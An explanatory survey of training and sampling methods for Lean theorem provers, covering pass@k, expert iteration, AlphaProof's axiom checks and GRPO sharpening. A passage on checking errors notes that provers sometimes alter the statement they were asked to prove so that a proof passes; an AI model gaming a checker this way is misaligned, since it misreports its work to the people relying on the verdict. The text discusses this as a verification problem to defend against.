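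Long proofs are rarely identical word for word, but they may still follow the same hopeless plan. This is hard to detect in whole proofs, but a step-by-step prover can compare proof states. According to Hubert and colleagues, AlphaProof merges tactics that lead to the same state, even if the hypotheses have different names or come in a different order, and keeps the tactic that is shorter and faster to run. REAP, the open search program, also discards any tactic that returns to a state already on the current path, according to Wang and colleagues.

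Training can make repeated sampling less effective. In the later stages of training Goedel-Prover-V2, pass@1 went up while pass@32 went down. For example, suppose a model has a 0.5 chance of proving one statement in a single attempt and a 0.05 chance of proving another, and training changes these chances to 0.9 and 0. Average pass@1 rises from 27.5% to 45%, but average pass@32 falls from about 90% to 50% because the model can no longer prove the harder statement.

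Lin, Tang and colleagues countered this by averaging the parameters of the trained model with those of the model it started from. Pass@1 fell as they gave the starting model more weight, but pass@32 was highest at an intermediate mixture. The best model for a single attempt is therefore not always the best one to sample many times.

Independent sampling also does not use Lean's error messages. When Goedel-Prover-V2 could revise each failed proof up to twice, it solved 57 PutnamBench problems with 32 attempts per problem, compared with 43 without revision. But an attempt with revisions can produce three proofs instead of one, so the budgets are not equal. Leang and colleagues argue that fresh attempts have an advantage because a revised proof often inherits an early mistake from the original.

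### Problems with several candidate answers

Many mathematics problems ask for a number, and a formal statement has to include that number before anyone can prove it. A common approach is to have another model suggest several answers and then try to prove a separate statement for each. If only one of eight candidates is right, most of the attempts go to statements that have no proof.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, trained a prover that handles all the candidates together. Given a statement with a blank for the answer and a list of candidates, it writes one proof and a short list of the values for which it predicts the proof will pass. When all the candidates are integers or decimals, the prover may also propose a number that is not on the list. The restriction to numbers prevents answers that merely restate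 the question. Without it, a prover asked for all real x with x² = 4 could answer "the set of x with x² = 4", and Lean would accept it.

The 1.7-billion-parameter version was tested with eight candidates per problem and five attempts per statement to see when exploring beyond the list is useful. The table gives the percentage of statements for which Lean accepted at least one value.

| Candidate list | Listed answers only | New answers allowed |
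|---|---|---|
| Right answer missing | 6.6 | 22.3 |
| Right answer present | 33.9 | 35.7 |

Exploration raised the pass rate by 15.7 points when the right answer was missing from the list and by 1.8 points when it was present. Searching further adds little if the list already contains something the prover can prove.

However, these figures count any value that Lean accepts, whether or not it answers the original problem. In the top left cell, every available answer was wrong, yet Lean accepted a proof of a wrong answer for 6.6% of the statements, which would be impossible if they had been translated faithfully. Some of the 22.3% must be wrong for the same reason, so the true benefit of exploration is uncertain.

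In these tests, Lean checked only the first two values the prover listed. Checking every candidate and every new proposal took 6.7 to 7.2 times as many Lean calls and raised the pass rate by only about two points. The prover evidently predicts fairly well which values will pass.

A language model suggested hundreds of answers to the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems that needed one. AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong answers, so it could concentrate its search on those that were left.

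### When rare success magnifies checking errors

Best-of-n filtering trusts every acceptance, so it also collects any mistakes in the checking process. Suppose each attempt is a true proof with probability p and a spurious pass with probability f. Out of n attempts, we expect np true proofs and nf spurious ones, so the spurious share of everything accepted is

f / (f + p)

The value of f in this table, one in a million, is an illustration and not a measurement:

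| p | Spurious share when f = 0.000001 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% |
| 0.0001 | 1% |
| 0.00001 | 9% |
| 0.0000001 | 91% |

An error rate that is harmless on easy statements can ruin the results on hard ones. If a statement is false, no attempt can be correct, so every acceptance is spurious. At an error rate of one in a million per attempt, 100,000 attempts at a false statement would have about a 10% chance of producing at least one spurious pass.

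Lean's kernel checks correctness far more reliably than most automatic tests. Brown and colleagues found that the official tests for 35 of 122 competitive programming problems rejected some solutions listed as correct. In formal proving, errors are more likely to come from the software around the kernel, which has to confirm that the model proved the requested statement and used no forbidden assumptions.

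Models sometimes change the statement they are asked to prove. Lin, Zhang and colleagues found that, before they trained their prover for this task, it often altered the template. Leang and colleagues therefore count a proof only if the original statement appears word for word in the output and the proof compiles without placeholders such as `sorry`. A text match alone is a fairly weak safeguard, since a script could contain the right statement in a comment and prove something else.

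AlphaProof needs a stronger check because its search uses unsound shortcuts. When it works on one subgoal, it temporarily closes the others with a private placeholder axiom. To look for a disproof, it uses another private axiom to switch to the negated statement. Under this axiom, any claim α follows from "α implies False". If α is `False`, then "False implies False" is trivially true, so the axiom proves `False`, and from that Lean can prove anything. These axioms are safe for bookkeeping during the search, but a finished proof must not depend on them.

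Every proof or disproof that AlphaProof finds therefore goes through a final check outside the search. The system writes the full statement and proof to a file and runs the standard Lean program on it. A separate command then confirms that the proof uses no axioms except the three that Lean users commonly accept:

- **Propositional extensionality:** two statements that imply each other are equal.
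- **Choice:** it is possible to pick an element from any collection known to be non-empty.
- **Quotient soundness:** when a construction groups related objects together, they count as equal in the result.

A proof that still relied on a placeholder would depend on a fourth axiom, and the check would reject it.

Checks of this kind cannot catch a correct proof of the wrong statement. Lin, Zhang and colleagues give an example in which 12 candies are shared among children who get 4 each, and the task is to find the number of children. The answer is 3, but the Lean translation required only a number that divides 12, so Lean accepts valid proofs for both 3 and 6.

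If a problem has only one answer but Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the translation into Lean must be wrong. A test based on this flagged 6.1% of the statements produced by three translation models. This is a minimum, because a mistranslated statement may still have only one provable answer, or the prover may fail to find a second. Hubert and colleagues report a much higher error rate on harder material. Shortly before the 2024 IMO, their translation system got 60% of 50 representative IMO problems right on its first try. Human experts translated the actual competition problems by hand.

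Mistranslated statements can still serve as practice problems in training, but they are a serious problem for anyone who wants the original question answered. More sampling doesn't help, because every attempt tries to prove the same wrong statement. Filtering can make such errors more common among the accepted proofs, since a translation that drops a condition is often easier to prove. In the main test by Lin, Zhang and colleagues, Lean accepted a proof for 46% of the statements, and 5.4% of all statements were flagged, which is nearly one in eight of those accepted. That share was higher on the harder problem sets, where fewer statements passed.

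## Expert iteration: training on the model's own accepted proofs

Best-of-n filtering leaves the model unchanged, so the ten-thousandth attempt at a statement has the same chance of success as the first. Expert iteration trains the model on its accepted proofs before the next batch of attempts. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) credits GPT-f with bringing the method into formal theorem proving in 2020. According to *MPS-Prover* (2025), most recent provers collect their training data this way.

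```
inputs: formal statements, human proofs, a base model, a starting model
current model = starting model
accepted = empty

repeat for each round:
    for each statement:
        make one or more attempts with the current model
        add every attempt that Lean accepts to "accepted"
    remove duplicates from "accepted"
    current model = base model, trained on the human proofs and "accepted"
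```

Step-by-step provers train on the pairs of proof state and tactic in each accepted proof, and whole-proof models train on the complete scripts. Some versions continue training the current model instead of restarting from the base model each round.

### Why the success probability rises

The training step uses ordinary maximum likelihood, which adjusts the parameters to make the example proofs as probable as possible. Suppose a model responds to a statement with correct proof A 1% of the time, correct proof B 3% of the time, and something Lean rejects the other 96%. A quarter of the accepted attempts are then A and three quarters are B. A model that fits these examples perfectly writes A 25% of the time and B 75% of the time, so p rises from 4% to 100%.

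Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, give the general formula. With π(y) for the old probability of attempt y and g(y) for the verdict,

new probability of y = π(y) g(y) / p

According to this formula, a single round would solve every statement with p above zero. Liu and colleagues point out that this doesn't happen in practice because the formula assumes infinitely many samples. If p = 0.0001 and the model makes 100 attempts, there is a 99% chance that the training data will contain no proof of the statement.

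A statement that already has an accepted proof also needs no further work, so a higher p on that statement is of little use in itself. The benefit comes from the other statements. The same parameters produce the tactics for all of them, and practice on the proved ones can improve the model's choices elsewhere. Consider a statement with a 10-step proof, a model that gets each step right with probability q, and 100 attempts per round:

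| q | p | Chance of at least one accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 9% |
| 0.6 | 0.006 | 45% |
| 0.7 | 0.028 | 94% |

If training on easier theorems raises q from 0.5 to 0.7, the model will probably prove this statement in the next round. The new proof then becomes training data and may help the model prove even harder statements.

Liu and colleagues analyse this feedback mathematically. A better model gets more attempts accepted, which gives it more training data for the next round. Let x be the model's average success rate. If we combine the constants and leave out a small correction, their guarantee (which holds with high probability) is

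next x ≥ 1 − γ − A/√x

Here γ is the share of statements that may be exceptionally hard for the model, and A shrinks as the model attempts more statements per round. For example, with γ = 0 and A = 0.2, a model that starts at 10% has guaranteed success rates of 37%, 67% and 76% after the first three rounds, and the guarantee levels off at about 77%. For a model that starts at 4%, the guarantee drops to zero after one round. Attempting more statements per round would lower the starting rate needed for the guarantee to grow and raise the level at which it settles.

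This is a lower bound, so a real model may do better. The theory's weak point is its assumption that all but a share γ of statements have a success probability of at least some fixed fraction of the average. Statements for provers often differ in p by several orders of magnitude, which makes γ large and the ceiling 1 − γ low. Liu and colleagues tested their predictions on an artificial graph task and on math problems in ordinary language, not on Lean proofs.

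### The 2022 experiments with GPT-f

Polu and colleagues ran the loop with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-f. They built the base model by pre-training on 300 billion tokens of web text and 72 billion tokens of mathematics and code, then fine-tuning on human proofs from the Lean 3 version of mathlib. To get the starting model, they had the base model search once for a proof of each of about 25,000 mathlib training statements, then trained it on the successful searches. The starting model also had a value function.

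In every round, the current model ran one best-first search for a proof of each training statement, with the usual budget of 512 expansions and 8 tactics per expansion. Polu and colleagues then restarted from the base model and trained it for one pass over the human tactics and the proof steps from the successful searches in all rounds so far.

They removed duplicate steps across all rounds, not just within each one, and found this important for stable training. Otherwise, a theorem that the model proves in every round would keep adding the same steps to the data. Removing duplicates is roughly like keeping a single proof tree for each statement, to which later searches add branches.

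Failed searches contributed nothing. Goals that a successful search visited but did not prove served as negative examples for the value function. Some of these goals may have been provable, since the search might have used its budget on other goals.

After eight rounds, pass@1 on mathlib-valid, a set of theorems held out from training, had risen from 56.3% to 62.6%. The improvement was logarithmic, at about two percentage points each time the number of rounds doubled. The number of training statements proved rose from 17,390 (67.8%) to 19,476 (76.0%).

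The training data already contained a human proof of each of those statements, so the model must have learned something from its own proofs that it had not learned from the human ones. By the end, the model had generated more than 90% of its training data. Polu and colleagues suggest that the model improved because it found new proofs of the same theorems and because it proved a few slightly harder theorems in each round.

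The average proof length fell from 4.8 to 4.0 tactics over the eight rounds. *BFS-Prover* (2025), a paper on a later step-by-step prover, reports that average length tended to rise and interprets this as a sign that the model was proving harder theorems. The value function in Polu and colleagues' searches favoured goals with short proofs, which may explain the difference. Either way, average proof length is an unreliable measure of progress.

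### Expert iteration compared with sampling alone

More attempts would have proved more theorems even without training, so Polu and colleagues ran a control loop that always sampled from the starting model. In both this loop and the expert iteration loop, they sampled 16 attempts at each mathlib-valid statement per round and counted the statements proved in any round so far.

Expert iteration still had an advantage in this comparison because it used additional compute to search for training proofs and to retrain the model. To adjust for this, Polu and colleagues fitted a curve to the control loop's results and shifted it to estimate how many statements the control loop would have proved if it had spent the additional compute on more attempts at mathlib-valid. Even after this adjustment, expert iteration improved substantially faster.

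The adjusted curve is an extrapolation, not the result of a run. The expert-iteration total also pools proofs from several models, whose attempts probably vary more than repeated samples from one model. Some of the advantage might come from that variety.

The benefit of training also depends on how many attempts the user can make. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports one round of expert iteration on mathlib theorems, with up to 1,000 attempts at each theorem that had no proof in the training data. The table compares its results under standard training with those of Polu and colleagues on mathlib-valid. The last column gives the net gain in proved statements as a share of those the earlier model failed to prove.

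| Experiment | Attempts | Before | After | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polu and colleagues, eight rounds | 1 | 56.3% | 62.6% | 14% |
| | 8 | 66.3% | 70.7% | 13% |
| | 64 | 72.0% | 75.8% | 14% |
| *Rethinking Fine-Tuning*, one round | 16 | 30.0% | 40.3% | 15% |
| | 256 | 46.05% | 52.65% | 12% |
| | about 4,000 | 55.55% | 58.55% | 7% |

In Polu and colleagues' experiment, training cut the failure rate by about the same proportion at 64 attempts as at one, so the trained model could evidently prove some theorems that the starting model missed in all 64 attempts. In the other experiment, the benefit was about half as large at 4,000 attempts as at 16. Much of that round's improvement probably came from theorems that the untrained model could already prove with enough attempts.

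### A test with graded inequalities

Mathlib theorems have no reliable difficulty scale, and the model had already trained on human proofs of many of them. Polu and colleagues avoided both problems with their inequality generator. It starts with well-known inequalities, such as Cauchy–Schwarz and the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, substitutes expressions for the variables, and combines the resulting inequalities, for example by adding or multiplying two of them.

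One of the simplest outputs is 2a(a − 68) ≤ (a − 68)² + a², which is the familiar inequality 2xy ≤ x² + y² with x = a and y = a − 68. A statement of depth 4 goes through four rounds of combination, after which the original inequalities are hard to recognise.

They generated 100 inequalities without proofs for each combination of seven depths (0 to 6) and eight levels of expression complexity, 5,600 in total. To introduce the model to this kind of problem, they formalized proofs of 100 separate statements of depth 1. They then ran expert iteration on the inequalities together with the mathlib training statements, and compared it with a control loop that sampled without retraining.

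Depth was the main source of difficulty. At depth 6, expert iteration proved six statements and the control loop proved none. The model had not been trained on any human proofs at that depth, so it had to reach it by training on its own proofs of shallower inequalities.

This is the clearest evidence in the paper that the loop can progress from easy statements to hard ones, but the effect is small, since six statements are less than 1% of the 800 at depth 6. The control loop made only one search per statement in each round, and a result of zero after so few searches can't rule out a small positive p, although Polu and colleagues describe depth 6 as completely out of reach of sampling. All of the inequalities also come from the same few rules, so a shallow proof is unusually good preparation for a deep one.

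### Results on competition problems

For a more natural test, Polu and colleagues formalized 327 exercises by hand, 302 from two math contest textbooks and 25 from a collection of competition problems. They combined these with the statements from mathlib and the synthetic inequalities, and the model attempted each exercise eight times per round. By the end, it had proved 100 of the 327.

They evaluated the resulting model on miniF2F, which shares no problems with the exercises:

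| Training | Validation, pass@1 | Validation, pass@64 | Test, pass@1 | Test, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.5% | 41.2% | 25.9% | 33.6% |
| Expert iteration on mathlib | 31.3% | 44.1% | 27.2% | 35.2% |
| Expert iteration on all three sets | 33.6% | 47.3% | 29.6% | 36.6% |

Adding the inequality and exercise statements raised every miniF2F score, but pass@1 on mathlib-valid was slightly lower than after training on mathlib alone (61.7% compared with 62.6%). On the miniF2F test set, the total improvement at 64 attempts was three percentage points, or about seven problems.

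The model trained on all three sets was the only one to prove two problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad, although one was much weaker than the original. Polu and colleagues saw the main limitation as an inability to chain more than two or three non-trivial steps of reasoning.

### Later versions of the loop

*Goedel-Prover* (2025) applies the method to whole proofs. In each round, the current model writes 16 proofs for each of 1.78 million statements. If Lean accepts more than one proof of a statement, only one, picked at random, goes into the training set. *Goedel-Prover* then trains the next model from the base model, as Polu and colleagues did, on the correct proofs from all rounds.

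*MPS-Prover*, a step-by-step system, went through 26 rounds and proved more than 30,000 theorems. This produced about six million training pairs, an average of roughly 200 per theorem. Since few proofs are 200 steps long, the data probably include many different proofs of the same theorems.

The loop can also train a model to repair proofs. In *Compile to Compress* (2026), the prover revises its latest failed attempt until Lean accepts it or the budget runs out. The successful revisions become training examples, balanced with problems that the model solved on its first try. Repeating the loop is especially useful here because the model's mistakes change as it improves, and it needs practice repairing the new ones.

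### AlphaProof's main training

AlphaProof ran expert iteration on a much larger scale and without separate rounds. According to Hubert and colleagues, many computers search for proofs in parallel while a learner continuously updates the network. The system trained on about 80 million machine translations of mathematics problems and a few thousand statements formalized by hand.

For each attempt, the system randomly chooses whether to prove the statement or disprove it, so even a false statement can supply training data. The system never trains on failed attempts. Failures affect only which statements it tries next and how much search it does on them.

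Each training batch consists of 90% state–tactic pairs from AlphaProof's own proofs and disproofs, and 10% pairs from human proofs in Mathlib. The policy learns to predict the tactic in each pair, using the same type of loss as in ordinary imitation learning, and the value function learns to predict the return. So although Hubert and colleagues call the process reinforcement learning and define a reward of −1 per tactic, the reward affects the policy only indirectly, by shaping the value function, which guides the search for proofs that the policy then imitates.

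The main training phase lasted about one million steps. Over that time, the share of training statements that AlphaProof had proved or disproved rose steadily, and so did its scores on three held-out benchmarks at a fixed search budget.

The amount of search needed for a given score also fell. The final network solved about 30% of historical International Mathematical Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, with only 300 simulations per problem, where a simulation is one pass of the tree search from the root to a leaf. Earlier versions of the network couldn't reach that level even with far more search. This supports the conclusion of Polu and colleagues' control experiment that training can produce results that an untrained model doesn't reach with a larger sampling budget.

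### Easy proofs crowd out hard ones

Expert iteration collects proofs in proportion to how easily the model finds them. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at each of two statements, with a success probability per attempt of p = 0.5 for one and p = 0.01 for the other. On average, it will find eight proofs of the first and 0.16 of the second, so the easy statement appears 50 times as often in the data. Keeping at most one proof per statement, as *Goedel-Prover* does, reduces the ratio to about 7 to 1. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that this kind of imbalance shrinks as the number of attempts per statement grows.

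Researchers have measured the imbalance in models that answer questions in ordinary language. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, sorted problems into five levels of difficulty. The original problems were spread fairly evenly across the levels, but the easiest level made up 51.1% of the self-generated training data and the hardest was almost absent. The share of hard problems shrank further with each iteration. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) found a similar decline in four language models.

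Neither paper studied formal proofs, and removing duplicates probably makes the problem less severe in provers. But rebalancing cannot add a proof that the model has not found.

### Smaller gains in later rounds

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* cites Dong and Ma, who developed the prover STP, as finding that expert iteration alone soon plateaus because the checker accepts too few proofs. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed example in *OptProver*, where they adapted a 7-billion-parameter prover, trained on competition problems, to mathematical optimization, the study of how to minimise or maximise functions.

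Li and colleagues' benchmark, OptBench, has 400 undergraduate-level problems. Two rounds of expert iteration raised pass@1 from 13.25% to 28.75%, and pass@32 from 32% to 50%. Each later round added less than the one before. They believe the model quickly learned to prove the easy and moderate problems, which left hard ones with long proofs and little room for error.

They also trained the model on proofs from two textbooks, which a language model had translated into Lean, but this made the prover worse. They attribute this to the textbook proofs' unfamiliar combinations of tactics. The model learned to produce steps in that style that Lean accepted but that did not bring it closer to a proof. Proofs that a model finds itself are already in a style it can use, which may be an advantage of expert iteration over imitation. However, the expert-iteration data were about three times as large, so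 style may not be the only reason for the difference.

Li and colleagues then added training on pairs of tactics from the same state. One tactic in each pair belonged to a successful proof, and the other had caused an error or had not led to a proof within the search budget. Suppose the goal is to show that a sum of terms u log(u/v) − u + v is at least zero, for positive u and v. A tactic can split off the sum of the v terms, which is easy to prove positive. The remaining sum, of terms u log(u/v) − u, can't be proved non-negative, because each term equals −1 when u = v = 1. Lean still accepts the split, and expert iteration alone never penalises it. With the paired training and a weighting scheme that reduced the influence of improbable tokens, pass@1 rose to 37.75% and pass@32 to 55.25%.

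Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FormalML*, tested a single round on a different task, filling small gaps in proofs about machine learning theory. They extracted 88,174 training problems from existing Lean projects, generated eight candidate proofs for each, and trained two whole-proof models on correct ones. They reported a gain of about 20% in pass@1, which could mean percentage points or a relative increase. About four fifths of the test problems correspond to a single line of a human proof. Expert iteration should work best in a first round on such short problems, and the experiment provides no evidence about later rounds.

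### Statements without easier relatives

If the checker has accepted none of the model's attempts at a statement, the statement can become easier for the model only through training on similar proofs of other statements. The depth-6 inequalities had thousands of related, shallower ones. A theorem that depends on an unusual construction may have no related statements, and then the loop can run for many rounds without making it any easier.

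The model's chance of proving the isolated theorem could even fall, because training moves probability towards the tactics that work on statements the model can already prove. If the isolated theorem needs a tactic that helps with none of those statements, the model will become less likely to try it.

Gaps in difficulty can cause the same problem within a single subject. Polu and colleagues' model never proved 227 of the exercises, which they took as a sign that the set had too few problems of intermediate difficulty. Training on human proofs does not always help either. After the last round, the model still had not proved about a quarter of the mathlib statements whose human proofs it had trained on.

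## Policy-gradient training and whether it finds new proofs

Expert iteration trains only on accepted proofs, while policy-gradient training also uses rejected attempts, by making them less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a version widely used for language models. Earlier methods trained a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO avoids that extra computation by comparing several attempts at the same problem.

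With a 0/1 verdict from a proof checker, one update works like this:

1. Sample a group of G attempts at one statement. The checker accepts s of them.
2. Give each accepted attempt a reward of 1 and each rejected attempt a reward of 0. The group's mean reward is m = s/G.
3. Subtract the mean from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation, √(m(1 − m)). The result is called the advantage.
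4. Adjust the parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The advantages simplify to

```
accepted attempt:   √((1 − m)/m)
rejected attempt:  −√(m/(1 − m))
```

If the checker accepts one attempt in eight, that attempt has an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others has −0.38. If it accepts four in eight, the advantages are 1 and −1. As Kim and Yun explain, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so GRPO doesn't distinguish the good steps of a failed proof from the bad ones.

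Two safeguards limit how far training moves the model. Clipping stops an accepted attempt from contributing to the update once its probability has grown by a set factor, such as 1.2. A second term penalizes the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution has drifted from that of a reference model.

### Groups without signal

If the checker rejects the whole group, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if it accepts the whole group. The probability of such a group is (1 − p)^G + p^G:

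| p | G = 8 | G = 32 | G = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 72% | 28% |
| 0.0001 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.7% |

To see what the remaining groups contribute, let S(y) again be the parameter change that most rapidly raises the log-probability of attempt y. Before clipping and the KL penalty, the advantages multiplied by S(y) add up to

√(s(G − s)) × (average S of accepted attempts − average S of rejected attempts)

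The factor in front is zero when all G attempts fail (s = 0) or all succeed (s = G). For a group of eight, it is 2.6 with one success and 4 with four, so a rare success still has considerable weight.

Expert iteration stores each accepted proof and can train on it in every later round, while GRPO normally uses each attempt for one batch of updates and then discards it. This matters for hard statements, where a model that finds one proof may not find another for thousands of attempts.

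Learning from rejections also makes errors in proof checking more harmful. Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, rechecked proofs that had exceeded their time limit in GRPO training. When Lean had enough time to finish checking, it accepted 58.1% of them. Expert iteration would not train on these proofs, but GRPO makes them less likely whenever another attempt in the group passes.

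### Evidence for sharpening

Researchers disagree about whether this training finds new solutions or mainly makes solutions that the starting model could already produce more likely, which is called sharpening. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that it mainly sharpens. They compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models usually did better with tens or hundreds.

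In one experiment, they used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while most of the loss in pass@256 came later. Five other policy-gradient algorithms gave results similar to GRPO's at 150 steps.

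A model can reach a correct final answer by luck, which could inflate the starting model's score at large k. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the starting model's solutions to 25 elementary problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid argument for 24 of them.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, counted the problems that models gained and lost through training, with up to thousands of attempts at each. The second model in ProRL, a series trained with unusually long reinforcement learning, solved 48 problems that its starting model had missed, but missed 175 that its starting model had solved. Many large improvements in pass@1 were on problems that the starting model could already solve. On a hard graph-colouring task, for example, training raised pass@1 from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

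### Reports of new solutions

The strongest counterexamples come from tasks where the starting model almost never succeeds. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model solved no puzzles from one synthetic family, even with 128 attempts, but solved every puzzle in the test set after several stages of reinforcement learning. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that the usual penalty for leaving the starting model's distribution suppresses discovery, and reports that a model trained with a different exploration method solved problems the starting model never did.

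Wu and colleagues also found exceptions to the general pattern on three puzzle tasks, where the first ProRL model kept its lead over the starting model at the largest number of attempts they tried. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a modest improvement in reasoning from prolonged training. However, it also reports on 29 elementary problems that another model answered correctly only after training. Before training, that model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts.

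In formal mathematics, Polu and colleagues' model proved depth-6 inequalities only after expert iteration, which also suggests that training can expand the range of theorems a prover can prove.

### What a pass@k comparison can show

A pass@k comparison can't show that a solution was absent from the starting model, since every output has some positive probability under full sampling. If 128 attempts all fail, the chance p that a single attempt succeeds could still be as high as 2.3%, by the 3/p rule from earlier. After 8,192 failures, the limit is about 0.04%. These tests couldn't distinguish a rise from p = 10⁻¹² to p = 0.1 from a rise from zero, and anyone limited to a realistic number of attempts would consider either one a discovery.

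Some experiments do make certain outputs impossible. Yue and colleagues used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95, which at each step keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability is at least 95%. A proof that needs a token outside this set has p = 0, but only because of the sampling method.

The opposite claim, that training destroyed the ability to solve a problem, has the same limitation. A trained model that fails all 256 attempts may have a p that is much lower than before but still above zero.

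Pass@k measures which model solves more problems with a given number of attempts. Yang (2026) shows in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* that separate error bars cannot establish that two curves cross, because the scores at different k reuse the same samples. Yang tested nine published models at their usual length limits, and only one showed a crossing that met the paper's statistical criterion, before correction for multiple tests. Length limits also distort the comparison, because untrained models tend to write longer answers. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, one starting model ran out of space in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for the trained version.

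On 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens, two small models fell about two percentage points behind their starting model at k = 128. Two larger models showed no statistically supported loss. In a separate experiment with up to 4,096 attempts at each of 3,000 problems, all four GRPO-trained models fell behind at around 200 attempts and stayed behind.

The losses were uneven across the hard problems. Before training, one model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Yang found that hard problems became easier on average, but 2–3% of the problems the starting model could solve had no observed successes after training, usually because the trained model kept repeating one wrong answer. If this happened on a training problem, GRPO would have trouble reversing it, since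 groups with no successes produce no correction.

This evidence supports the claim that current training commonly results in sharpening, but not that reinforcement learning is limited to it. Almost all of the evidence comes from tasks with short final answers or program tests. Lean removes the problem of lucky guesses, but a formal proof can fail in many more places.

### GRPO with a proof checker

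He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, studied sharpening in Lean. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a whole-proof model trained on example proofs, and ran GRPO on 9,600 theorems with 32 attempts each. On 200 held-out theorems, training clearly raised pass@k for k up to 16 but lowered it at the largest values of k, which went up to 512.

Their explanation starts with how the proofs that matter depend on k. Suppose one update makes a correct proof 20% more likely. If its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6, pass@1 gains ten percentage points but pass@512 stays at almost 100%. If its probability rises from 1/512 to 1.2/512, pass@1 barely changes, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%. To improve pass@512, training therefore has to raise the probability of correct proofs that the model rarely writes.

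To check whether GRPO does this, he and colleagues ranked the 32 attempts at each theorem by their original probability and measured how often training had made the accepted ones more likely. Training usually raised the probability of accepted proofs that were already likely, but almost never that of the least likely ones, a pattern they call rank bias. Nothing in the GRPO formula favours likely proofs, so they suspect that the bias comes from the optimizer, which turns gradients into parameter changes. They found the same bias in a toy problem with 128 possible actions.

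Their correction, the unlikeliness reward, changes the reward to

r = g(Y) × (1 − β (G − rank)/G), with β = 0.25

where g(Y) is Lean's verdict and the rank increases from the most to the least likely attempt in the group. An accepted proof gets about 0.75 if it was the most likely attempt and about 1 if it was the least likely. Rejected attempts still get 0.

For example, suppose Lean accepts only the most and least likely of four attempts. Under ordinary GRPO, both have an advantage of 1. With the correction (counting ranks from 0), the advantages are 0.77 for the more likely proof and 1.21 for the less likely one. In a group where nearly every attempt passes, the most likely accepted proofs can have a negative advantage.

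He and colleagues also tried taking more optimization steps on each batch. The likely proofs reach the clipping limit in the first steps, so later steps act mainly on the unlikely ones. This also worked, but each extra pass added about 70 seconds to a batch that took 120 seconds to generate and check.

The table shows how many of the 9,600 training theorems each method proved in a single pass through the data. The model had not trained on a theorem before attempting it.

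| Method | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| No training | 7,707 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two optimization passes | 8,008 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward and two passes | 8,065 |

The last three methods also used a stronger KL penalty. In a control run, that penalty alone kept pass@k from falling but improved it little. Ordinary GRPO proved 153 more theorems than sampling without training, so even without the corrections, it extended what the model could prove in 32 attempts.

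For a larger run, they trained the same starting model on 11,000 theorems with the unlikeliness reward and two passes. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, which DeepSeek trained from that model with GRPO, provides a comparison:

| Model | Held-out theorems, pass@32 | Held-out theorems, pass@128 | miniF2F test, pass@32 | miniF2F test, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.3% | 83.1% | 47.1% | 49.2% |
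| Unlikeliness reward and two passes | 84.3% | 88.8% | 48.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 84.8% | 87.5% | 49.2% | 51.2% |

On miniF2F, the gain at 128 attempts was only three or four problems. DeepSeek's model also improved at 128 attempts on both sets, so ordinary GRPO does not always lower results at that number of attempts. But DeepSeek has not released its training theorems, so they may overlap with the held-out set.

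Smaller Lean experiments mostly show models becoming more reliable on theorems they could already prove in some attempts. In *LeanConjecturer* (2025), a model made 128 attempts at each of 192 conjectures in topology. Between the first and tenth passes of GRPO training, accepted attempts rose from 2,306 to 3,657, but conjectures proved rose only from 48 to 49. Milikic and colleagues report that one pass of GRPO raised pass@1 on miniF2F to 62.4% while pass@32 fell from 72.8% to 71.3%, a difference of about four problems.

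In *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, Burton (2026) claims a more severe loss of diversity. In his tests, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL proved 42 of the 244 miniF2F problems with 32 attempts per problem and the same number with 64. Varying the prompts, mostly by supplying different opening tactics, raised the total at 64 attempts to 60.

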